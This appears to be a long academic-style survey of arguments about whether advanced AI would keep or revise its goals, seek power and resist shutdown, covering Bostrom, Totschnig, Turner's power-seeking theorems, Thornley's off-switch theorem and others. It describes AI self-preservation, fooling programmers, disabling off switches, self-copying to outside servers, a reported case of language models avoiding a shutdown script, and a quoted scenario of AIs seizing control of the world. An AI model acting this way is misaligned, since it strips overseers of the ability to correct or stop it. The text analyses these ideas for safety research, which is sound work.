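Deutsch would probably object earlier in the argument. If he is right that a creative system needs values to choose its problems, a system with no preferences could not do a scientist's work. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by putting any agency that creative thought requires into separate code that people can inspect. Human scientists could also choose the problems. It is unclear whether that would be enough for a major discovery, but a working Scientist AI would help to answer the question.

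### Systems that follow norms

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asks why anyone expects advanced AI to have goals. If every superintelligence mathematically had to pursue a goal, people could only try to make it a good one. But if advanced AI will have goals because people choose to build it that way, they could build something else just as useful. He suggests a system that follows norms, the rules of conduct a community expects its members to keep.

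Norms mostly limit how people act and leave the outcome open. A shop assistant who follows the norm against lying will not lie to a customer today to prevent ten lies tomorrow. A machine whose goal is to minimise the number of lies in the world might do so, and it would also have a reason to stay switched on. A machine that follows norms has much less reason to resist being switched off, since it breaks no norms while it is off, and one of its norms can be to stop when its owner tells it to.

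Thorstad illustrates such a disposition with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, other things being equal, but prefers to drop it once asked. The dog can do this without doubting that the thing is good to eat, whereas Russell's robot would have to be unsure.

Norms can conflict, they give little guidance in new situations, and they can be bad. A machine that followed the norms of a slaveholding society would have returned runaways to their owners. Deutsch's free mind could have seen that this was wrong and refused, whereas a norm-follower would have to wait for people to change the norm. This dependence on people is a real drawback, but it also keeps the machine from acting on moral conclusions that its makers cannot check.

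Shah's suggestion assumes that training can make a system keep to norms even when breaking one would get a better result. Training that rewards results encourages the system to break norms in those cases. One way to make the norms more definite is to use the law, which is already written down and which courts interpret. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* mentions a research article on "law-following AI" and efforts to build a field around it.

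### Whether goal-directed systems would win

Even if all of these designs worked, people might still build goal-directed systems, and those might outcompete the safer ones. A company whose agent pursues profit by any means could take customers from a company whose agent stops to ask permission or refuses to mislead anyone.

The off-switch game assumes that nothing is lost by waiting for the human, but in business waiting takes time. In the papers' example, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting at once, so deferring is the worse choice if the delay loses more than 4. For a robot that is 90% sure, that threshold falls to 1. Competitors whose machines act without asking gain most when the machines are usually right, which is also when people are most tempted to trust them. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety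 tax" in lost performance, and that people should find out how much AI systems resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it.

Companies are already choosing agents. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in them to create virtual employees that could do almost any job. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs. Some people would also like to create an AGI for much the same reasons that others want a child, and a machine that only answers questions would not satisfy them.

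The objection is about what people will build, so it gives no reason to think the safer systems would turn on anyone. It is also weaker where buyers care about more than results. A hospital may prefer a system that reports its uncertainty, and a company that has to pay for its agent's frauds may come to value one that follows the law. But if a single reckless system could do irreparable harm, it isn't enough for most buyers to choose well.

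Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2025 proposal that only global coordination can end such a race. They hope countries will agree on limits more easily if most of the benefits of AI are available without agents. Until then, they would use Scientist AI as a guard on the agents that companies build anyway, so it could supplement agents as well as replace them. But they say the guard must be at least as capable as the system it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies, and its new funding is small compared with what they spend.

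## Whether a general mind would change the goals it starts with

Deutsch expects a free mind to improve its goals as it learns, whereas Goertzel expects a compassionate one to stay compassionate. In a well-known AI safety argument for stable goals, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and so defines what a system is trying to bring about. The argument applies to a goal of making paperclips as much as to compassion.

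### Why an agent would protect its goal

Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and could edit its own code so that it wanted stamps instead. It predicts that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a million stamps but no paperclips if it changes its goal. It makes this decision while it still wants paperclips, so it places no value on the stamps and doesn't edit the code.

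Bostrom calls an intelligent agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". The agent will still change its instrumental goals as it learns. He thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation, at least for software. A program that can copy itself may lose little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another still pursues the same goal. But if someone rewrites the goal in every copy, none of them will pursue the original goal.

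*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts this argument in mathematical terms and looks for cases where it fails. It finds that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have then could give itself a very easy goal, such as owning one paperclip, and score perfectly. "Harmless" here means only that the agent keeps its goal, so an agent with the goal of making paperclips would be no safer for people if it met both conditions.

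*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require a machine to keep its goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. A machine that drops its goal of making paperclips has not failed in this way before the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so at no point does it fail to pursue a goal it has.

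This argument gives little reason to expect the machine to change its goal, though it may be right about the word "irrational". When the machine considers the edit, it still wants paperclips, and whatever makes it choose actions that lead to paperclips will also make it reject the edit. A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* similarly said that the systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill, without needing a theory of rationality.

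### When a goal favours its own replacement

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change a final goal on purpose. If others can inspect its goals and will not deal with an agent that might break its word, it may win their trust by making promise-keeping a final goal. Others may also have preferences about what it wants, and it could have a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. And if part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory but will hardly ever affect a decision, it may be better off deleting that part.

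*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives a more dramatic example. A more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. The paperclip maker works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explores other cases of this kind, including one in which programmers question their paperclip-making AI about its plans. The AI would do best to keep its goal and fool them into letting it become more intelligent. If it can't fool them, it may get more paperclips by making itself truly unwilling to kill people, and it would still be unwilling once it became powerful enough to kill everyone.

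In all these cases, the agent uses its old goal to choose the new one, so the cases don't show that an agent could judge its goals impartially. But they do suggest that a system's makers could bargain with it if they could check its goals. If the makers couldn't check, pretending to change would usually serve the system's existing goals better than changing.

One of Bostrom's human examples is harder to explain this way. Someone deciding to have a child may not much like children, yet predict that she will love her own child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or may want a role that brings about the change. This is probably true of some parents. But he also says people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those goals are.

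### Goals that survive free criticism

In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Tyre argues that a goal can last even if its owner is free to criticise and change it. His example is a hypothetical safe pill that permanently alters a person's sex drive. He reports that asexual people would refuse a pill that raised theirs, because it would give them a new need to meet and they often find sex unappealing. People with a high sex drive would refuse one that removed it, because they would have much less sex. Tyre calls both conditions self-stabilising because each group could change but prefers not to.

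His evidence, which comes from worksheets he has handed out at workshops, is weaker than it first seems. According to his footnote, the worksheet asked people which button they would press if they had to choose between making everyone in the world asexual and making everyone bisexual. Their answers may reflect what they think would be good for the world as much as what they want for themselves.

Tyre also imagines a pill that removes empathy. Most people would be horrified at the idea of taking it, but he guesses that many high-functioning sociopaths would refuse a pill that gave them empathy. He acknowledges that this guess is speculation, based on remarks he vaguely remembers from a sociopath's memoir.

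People want to lose some of their desires. Many smokers would take a pill that ended their craving for cigarettes, and Tyre thinks it might be good to train himself out of anger. These desires are unstable because they conflict with other things the person wants, as when someone disapproves of his anger because it hurts his friends.

A paperclip maximiser would have nothing like this to weigh against its goal. Tyre imagines an AGI that can reason, do good science and think of new goals, but wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. It would adopt another goal only if doing so would lead to more paperclips. It might therefore adopt learning metallurgy as an instrumental goal, but probably not protecting wildlife. The AGI could listen to any argument against paperclips and judge it fairly, but only by this standard, so Tyre thinks trying to persuade it would be futile.

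Critical rationalists may doubt that such a mind is possible. Tyre replies that this doubt is hard to reconcile with their own belief in the universality of computation. That is a good answer, but it shows only that such a mind could exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a version of the orthogonality thesis and is careful to argue only that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He does not try to show how an agent's goals and intelligence can vary over time.

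A real AGI might well start with many goals, as people do, and these could conflict. It might also come to value its instrumental goals for their own sake, as the person who took up bell-ringing to please a friend came to value bell-ringing. Tyre mentions this possibility in a footnote but dismisses it as a side issue and breaks off mid-answer. It deserves more attention, since his paperclip maximiser is stable partly because he assumes its one standard never changes.

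A system can also influence its goals while it is still learning them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an AI which learns values while it acts must already have some. Those early values affect what it does, which can affect the values it ends up with. For example, a household robot meant to learn its owner's wishes by asking her might avoid questions whose answers would stop it doing what it already likes. Armstrong writes that most values would lead an agent to prevent any further change to its values.

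### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig begins with two objections to the standard argument, which he calls "the finality argument", and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes reorient their lives, as when a political campaigner gives up her cause for her family, so a machine might do the same. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left people with a jumble of drives and no real final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a clear one. The second is that an intelligent agent ought to reconsider its goals. Defenders reply that this may be true only of human intelligence, and that an AI might regard what people call obstinacy as valuable consistency. Totschnig thinks both replies have some merit.

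Totschnig's main objection is that the argument treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes about the world. A general AI would develop an understanding of the whole world, including itself, and he argues that this could change both what its goal means to it and whether it accepts the goal. Goals and beliefs seem separate in self-driving cars because engineers could program the same car either to take passengers home or to knock over stop signs, but such a car can learn nothing outside road traffic.

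Totschnig borrows an example of how a goal's meaning can change from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A machine with the goal of making paperclips has to decide what counts as one. Once it has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, the machine has to decide whether the pieces of bent wire it makes are still paperclips. If it decides they are not, it will stop long before it has converted the universe into paperclips. Petersen thought designers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on other terms and ultimately on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If the theories behind these terms turn out to be wrong, the machine will have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

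He compares the machine to a person today who has to carry out an order about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. She could decide the order makes no sense, or try to work out what the people who gave it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Judges face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

Totschnig thinks an AI that reinterprets its goal is, for practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal will be. Defenders can say that the machine still has the same goal in name, but he thinks this gives its makers little control, since they can't predict how it will interpret the words.

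He is persuasive about a vague goal such as serving humanity, since an AI's view of what people are could greatly affect what it thinks serves them. His argument is less persuasive for the goal of making paperclips. Physicists changed their understanding of length when they accepted relativity, but they could still recognise a three-centimetre wire. An AI that discovered new physics might likewise describe the same wire differently and carry on making paperclips. Even if an AI does have to reinterpret its goal, the new interpretation might not be better for people.

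### Whether a mind would ask if its goal is valid

Totschnig argues that a general AI would pursue a goal people gave it only if the goal seemed valid according to the values it recognised. He reasons that such an AI would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves and that a goal with no such basis is "irrelevant and moot". He considers this argument about acceptance "incontrovertible".

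Philosophers disagree about where values come from, and Totschnig considers four possibilities: they are part of the objective world, or they come from reason, from an agent's evolution or from its own will. He argues that on any of these views, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in the right source. He thinks people do the same when they reorient their lives, so a messy psychology is not always the reason they change direction.

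Totschnig's argument is less conclusive than he claims. An agent needs no further reason for a final goal, so an AI could conclude that nothing justifies making paperclips and make them anyway. In the same way, a man may know that nothing justifies his devotion to one football club over another and still go to every match. Totschnig's argument works only if the AI cares whether its goals are valid, and Tyre would say that this concern is one of the dispositions the AI starts with. The argument seems weakest if values come from an agent's own will, because it is unclear what an AI whose will is already set on paperclips would discover that should change its mind.

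An AI might care about justification, especially if it learned to think from human writing, in which people often ask one another for reasons. That would make Totschnig's prediction plausible for such an AI, but not for every general mind.

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* raises a related objection. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control seems to assume general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis assumes only skill at finding means to ends. If the two claims are about different kinds of intelligence, combining them doesn't show that AI is dangerous. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* gives an answer that applies to both kinds. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and sometimes would, though how often is unclear. It would then act on whatever goals it had, old or revised. Being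 able to question its goals therefore doesn't guarantee that a mind will change them, or change them for the better.

Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on present machines, which blindly carry out their tasks. The ethicist Pär Segerdahl (2022) wonders whether modelling it on people is any better. He suspects that people in this discussion assume they should project some human self-image onto future AI, and argue only about which image is right. This is a fair worry about both sides, because nobody has observed how a general artificial mind treats its goals over many years.

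### The law it would give itself

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, but that people also have no reason to hope for a superhuman AI that stays under their control.

The reassuring conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. He set out to show that a general AI "may very well" change its final goal, so it may also keep the one it has. He also says that its view of the world may be stranger than any in human history. If so, nobody can rule out that it will adopt a goal as bad for people as making paperclips.

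Totschnig raises this problem himself at the start of his paper. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself a law, and he asks which law a fully autonomous AI would give itself and how confident we can be that it would include respect for people. He doesn't answer these questions, though they matter more to the AI's makers than whether the AI is autonomous.

Whether an AI that changed its goals would turn against its creators may depend on where values come from. If reason requires respect for persons, as Immanuel Kant thought, an AI that found its values through reason might come to respect people. It might also do so if it were an objective moral fact that people deserve respect and the AI cared about such facts. But if values come from an agent's evolution or its own will, an AI with a very different history could develop values that have nothing to do with people. Totschnig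 expects the original goal to change in each case, so his argument gives no reason to think the outcomes that are good for us are more likely.

### A computer scientist's commentary

In her commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that people are highly likely to build AIs that change their goals. But she thinks this could happen simply because the AIs reason imperfectly. An agent that wants to protect its utility function has to predict which actions would alter it. To predict this without error, the agent would need a perfect model of reality, as complex as reality itself. So it could change its goal by accident, while doing something it believed was safe.

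A general mind would have many opportunities to change its goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) notes that an AI acting in the world could alter itself indirectly, for instance by manipulating the person who controls it, influencing the development of a later AI or exploiting its own bugs. It might do so by mistake, either because it knew too little or because it chose badly given what it knew.

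Dennis adds that an AI might not maximise anything. If time is short, it may take the first action that seems good enough, or it may prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected value. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state that a system either reaches or doesn't, like having enough paperclips, and the system need not have a final goal. Such systems do not fit the standard argument well.

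She also questions whether an agent must be able to change its final goal to count as fully autonomous. Her example is an AI that always aims to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until it judges there are enough, then switches to making something else that people need. Its final goal never changes, but many people would call it autonomous because it is flexible about everything else.

In every route to new values that Totschnig describes, the AI acquires the values for itself. Dennis points out that its makers might instead impose values on it. If they could specify those values accurately and make them permanent, the AI might be both fully autonomous and friendly. Nobody knows how to reliably specify values accurately or make them permanent, and Dennis accepts that if an AI's values can change, people will have to keep worrying about whether its values match theirs.

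Dennis gives good reasons to doubt that an AI's goals will stay fixed, but those reasons don't support the hope that its goals will improve. An accidental change to an AI's utility function has no particular tendency to make the AI kinder.

### Noticing a mistake and caring about it

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that an intelligent machine would correct a badly written goal by itself. He attacks a story in which programmers tell a machine to maximise human happiness and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whatever anyone says. Such a machine, he says, would know that its knowledge is incomplete, its concepts are vague and its design may contain mistakes. If its programmers told it that the plan came from a design error, it would have good reason to think they might be right. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as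 infallible while knowing that they aren't.

Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could accept this contradiction. He predicts that the machine would redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human brains do, and would make the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions a very secure part of the design. He writes that the story makes sense only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers object.

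But a machine could give that reply without contradicting itself. If it believes the drip will make people happy when in fact it will kill them, its own goal gives it a reason to listen. If the drip would instead produce exactly the brain state that its code scores most highly, the machine can accept that it is fallible, and that the programmers meant something else by "happiness", and still find no error in its plan, because it was never trying to do what they wanted. Similarly, a couple who use contraception may know why sexual desire evolved without feeling that they ought to have children.

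Loosemore quotes much the same reply from Yudkowsky to an earlier critic. Yudkowsky said that people tend to imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and corrects it, when the code itself determines how the machine behaves. Programmers could instruct the machine to satisfy them, but it might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objects that a machine supposed to consult the programmers before acting would violate that requirement if it rewired them first. He is right about such a machine, but Yudkowsky was describing one that tries to maximise their satisfaction, so the machine's behaviour depends heavily on the exact instruction.

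Loosemore's argument works much better for a machine like Russell's, whose aim is to do what people want. If people tell such a machine that it has misunderstood them, they give it evidence about its goal. Loosemore may also be right that a mind which balances many considerations is less likely to become fixated on one badly worded instruction. Modern language models are neural networks, so they are more like the systems he recommends than the logical machines he criticises. But his main example of such a system is humanity, and some humans understand very well what others want from them without caring about it.

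### Why goals that can change are not clearly safer

If a machine's goals last, it will keep the one it starts with, whether that is a terrible goal or a sincere wish to help people. If its goals can change, a bad one may improve and a good one may be lost. These possibilities do not simply cancel out, because a bad goal has to change in the right direction to become safe, while a good one could go wrong in many directions.

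The difference grows over time. Suppose, for illustration, that any AGI has a 1% chance each year of changing its final goal. An AGI that started with a good goal would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. One that started with a bad goal would have about a 90% chance of keeping it for ten years, which could be long enough to do irreparable harm. According to Tyre's summary, critical rationalists accept that a powerful AGI might get stuck on bad ideas for a while and do a lot of damage before it got free of them.

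A mind that is willing to change its own goals may also be unwilling to let its makers change them. Someone who has converted from one religion to another would probably resist a surgeon who wanted to alter her beliefs. She converted for reasons that seemed good to her, and surgery would change her beliefs without giving her any reasons. Similarly, an AGI could revise its goals often and still disable its off switch to protect its current ones.

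Flexible goals would be reassuring if there were a reason to expect them to move towards concern for people. If Deutsch is right that criticism tends to lead to better moral ideas, there is such a reason. Totschnig's argument doesn't provide one, and neither does an AI's inability to predict the effects of its own actions. Flexible goals would be a problem for Goertzel, because his compassionate AGI would have to keep its first goals through every change it made to itself.

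## Whether aims that nobody assigned lead to conflict with people

A mind could choose its own aims, and revise them often, without ever wanting to hurt anyone. In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Tyre accepts that even very alien goals do not imply a wish to destroy civilisation. But he argues that any goal that does not explicitly value human life is easier to achieve with more materials and computing power, and that people are in the way of getting both.

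The argument from instrumental convergence applies to many possible goals, so the objection that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser addresses only one of them. Bostrom thinks we may be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if we know "virtually nothing" about its final goals. If he is right, leaving an AI system without an assigned goal does not avoid the risk of conflict with people.

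Modest goals may not prevent conflict either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it lost nothing by using the resources and had nothing better to do.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent is always in one of a number of states and its actions determine, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a score, and shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. They keep the world fixed and ask which actions would be best under most reward functions.

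Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, or stay on and finish in one of three other end states. It is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. We don't know how much it values each of the four end states, so we draw their values independently from the same continuous distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest value, so there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on. If staying on can lead to n end states, the chance is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten end states and 99% for ninety-nine.

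The theorem does not need the draws to be random. Take any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four ends. Being off gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other ends gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. Their result for shutdown is

P(another end) ≥most P(off)

Here P is the probability that an end is best for an agent whose reward function is drawn from some distribution. "≥most" means that, for any distribution, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the left side as favour the right. When the values are drawn independently from one distribution, rearranging them makes no difference, so the ordinary inequality holds.

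The theorem applies equally to any single end state. A robot that can go anywhere in a room will probably not stay forever in a given spot, although it may pass through it. Shutdown is different because the robot cannot pass through it to reach somewhere else. The same is true of death in the video game Pac-Man, so most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

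By the power of a state, Turner and colleagues mean how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 - γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) - R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over reward functions. γ sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each value in the small example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and being on with three ends available has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

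This kind of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it need not involve controlling anyone. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek it would disempower others. Seeking power is also not always the best choice. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3, and for two thirds of randomly drawn goals, going to the more powerful state is a detour.

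### Agents that choose imperfectly

The first theorem applies to agents that always find the best course of action, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this requirement. It requires only that an agent be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its settings can change which outcome it brings about.

In their version of Pac-Man, the agent either dies, gets a cherry or gets an apple. Suppose it values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, so it prefers death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Every assignment of values that leads to death therefore has two variants that lead to survival. More generally, if every assignment that leads to death has n variants of its own that lead elsewhere, at least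 n times as many assignments lead elsewhere as lead to death.

Some very poor decision-makers pass this test, including one that picks an outcome at random and one that reads a number from one to six and dies only if the number is one. An agent that chooses death whatever its settings fails the test, because nothing can redirect it.

The settings could be the rewards an AI received in training, or anything else that determines its starting dispositions, so the result could apply to an AI that arrived at its aims by itself, without anyone assigning it a goal. Applying the result would still require some reason to think that the AI's actual settings were typical of their orbit.

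Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods make agents more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could make it fetch a sword from another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and probably could be redirected in this way. They wrote in 2022 that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because the agent could not learn to stay on against its designers' wishes. That remark is now out of date, at least inside a test, because language models have avoided a shutdown script to finish their maths problems.

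Turner and Tadepalli also list cases that should worry us less. An AI might share human interests, in which case people may want it to protect itself. It might not be retargetable. Or changing its settings might change its actions without making it choose between final outcomes. A system that follows norms, as Shah suggests, could be the last kind, because its norms are about how to act. Turner and Tadepalli think such systems are less concerning but also less useful.

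### What resisting shutdown costs

In the small example, the agent can stay on without effort or risk. A real AI would have to work to avoid shutdown, and it might fail or provoke people into doing something worse to it. Suppose again that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but that resisting lowers the value of every end the agent can reach by staying on by a fixed amount. The table shows how often resisting is still the best choice.

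| Cost of resisting | Three ends available | Ninety-nine ends available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |

A small penalty for resisting makes little difference to how often resisting is best, especially when the agent has many options. A large penalty can outweigh any number of options. With a penalty of 0.5, resisting is best at most half the time, however many options the agent has.

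In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates what would be useful to have with what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

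Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He finds that such an agent is more likely than one choosing at random to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement. In his view, these results "at best weakly" support the conclusion that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

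His bias towards having more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues found. He stresses that it is not a bias towards survival or power in the ordinary sense, though they may lead to the same choice in a particular case. An agent that had already arranged everything to its liking might have no choices left that it cared about, and so might let people switch it off. The bias against leaving things to chance could push an agent towards or away from conflict, since fighting its makers is a gamble and so is depending on people who may change their minds.

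Some people reply to Gallow that gaining power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so they are making an assumption about its desires after agreeing to make none. This is a good answer about time and effort, which an AI might or might not mind spending, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed whatever it wants.

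Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power. For example, an AI might have to choose between a larger computing budget and the trust of the people who run it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For example, surviving until tomorrow may improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal compared with dying now, but not compared with finishing the job today.

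### Whether chosen aims would be like random ones

Drawing a mind's aims at random is a way to represent our ignorance of them, not a prediction of how it will get them. We do know something about those aims, however. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

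Deutsch expects an AGI's aims to come from criticism within a culture, and Tyre expects them to grow out of its starting dispositions, so neither expects all aims to be equally likely. Tyre's argument can still hold if most of the aims an AGI might plausibly reach take no account of people, but the theorems do not establish that.

The aims could also be worse than randomly chosen ones. A system that learned from human writing might pick up ambition or a fear of death along with kindness. People who choose their own aims often want money and influence, and some want them for their own sake.

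Thorstad discusses an attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar to take training into account. They assume that training determines what an agent will do in situations like those it has already met, but that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. So in a new situation, any reward function that favours shutdown has equally likely variants that favour something else. As the number of other options increases, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

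Thorstad thinks this badly underestimates what agents learn. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have probably never been in this situation, but you are not equally likely to do each of these things, because you already know that stealing is wrong and snakes are dangerous. Similarly, an AI that had learned to honour shutdown requests might well honour one in a new situation. Thorstad is right that today's models learn general features of situations. Whether they learn to honour shutdown requests, rather than to finish whatever they have started, depends on how people train them.

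### An agent that cares about more than one thing

Thorstad also objects that an agent may have many final goals, and that these could include respect for human wishes. Surviving might help it with one goal and hurt another. For example, an AI might want both to do research and to respect its makers' wishes. If they ask it to shut down, the first goal gives it a reason to refuse and the second a reason to agree. To predict what it will do, we need to know how much weight each goal has.

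The earlier table applies here too, because an agent that values honouring the request at 0.5 will behave exactly like one that loses 0.5 by resisting. With three ends available, it will resist 27% of the time, compared with 75% if it placed no value on honouring the request. This supports Thorstad's claim that one cannot infer resistance from the usefulness of survival alone. But 27% would be far too high for an AI that could do serious damage, so caring a little about human wishes would not be enough.

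Another gap he points out in the argument is that an AI might avoid shutdown in many ordinary situations but still stop when continuing would cause a catastrophe, since that would set back many of its goals. For instance, it might copy itself to a rented server and continue its research without hurting anyone. That would be opposition to its creators, because they could no longer stop it, but it would be very far from human extinction.

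Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may want power without wanting it enough to destroy all its rivals, partly because it may care at least modestly about the people in those rival countries. An AI with the same modest concern for people might leave them alone if doing so barely hindered its other aims. It would be more dangerous if people were a serious obstacle to something it cared about much more than it cared about them.

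### Thornley's theorem about the off switch

Elliott Thornley proved another theorem, which Thorstad examines. It concerns an agent with a shutdown button that somebody may press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average. Trying to prevent a press is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and trying to cause one is worth 4.6.

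An agent that values staying on more than being off will interfere with its shutdown button to stay on. If it valued being off more, it would try to get itself switched off instead. Thornley shows that this holds in general for agents that meet six conditions. Most are standard requirements of consistent choice, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most important condition for this debate is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered.

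Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to shut down, and that a request can change its mind. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, much as the owner's decision is evidence for the robot in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about human wishes will distinguish between interfering with a shutdown button and doing so after people have asked it to stop. It would then not meet Thornley's last condition, so the theorem would not apply to it.

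His reply works for an AI that gives some weight to people, but not for a paperclip maximiser, which could understand its makers' fears without sharing them. Thorstad accepts that one could assume such indifference, but says the assumption needs its own defence. He argues that it goes well beyond the claim that AIs will not always do what we want, since an agent can disobey people without being willing to kill them.

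The theorem allows for an agent that does not prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The agents learned to choose more or less at random between a short game and a long one, and collect nearly as many coins as they could in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that they lose coins they could have collected by always choosing the long game. A further difficulty is that a mind free to revise its aims might come to care how long it lived.

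### Whether curious machines would keep us

In a conversation that Tyre quotes, one of his opponents imagined a community of AGIs that want only to understand the universe. The AGIs would have to cooperate, so they would need to know about politics. Much of that knowledge is in how people live together, not just in books, so the AGIs would have an interest in keeping human civilisation going.

Tyre first replies that this would be bad even if it were true. People would be living as if in a zoo, safe only until the AGIs had nothing more to learn from them.

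He also doubts that the AGIs would need us. People are not very good at cooperating, and AGIs would face different problems, since they might be able to read each other's source code or copy themselves. In the scenario he was responding to, they would also think a thousand times faster than we do. They could run their own experiments and probably find better ways to organise themselves than any human society has found.

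If AI systems did want to study people, letting eight billion of us run the planet would be an inefficient way to do it. Tyre says that in their place he would read all the books, record how economies and governments work, and then seize control of the world. He would put groups of people into situations designed to test how they cooperate. If possible, he would scan everyone's brain, destroying it in the process, and run copies, which don't need food, whenever he needed new subjects.

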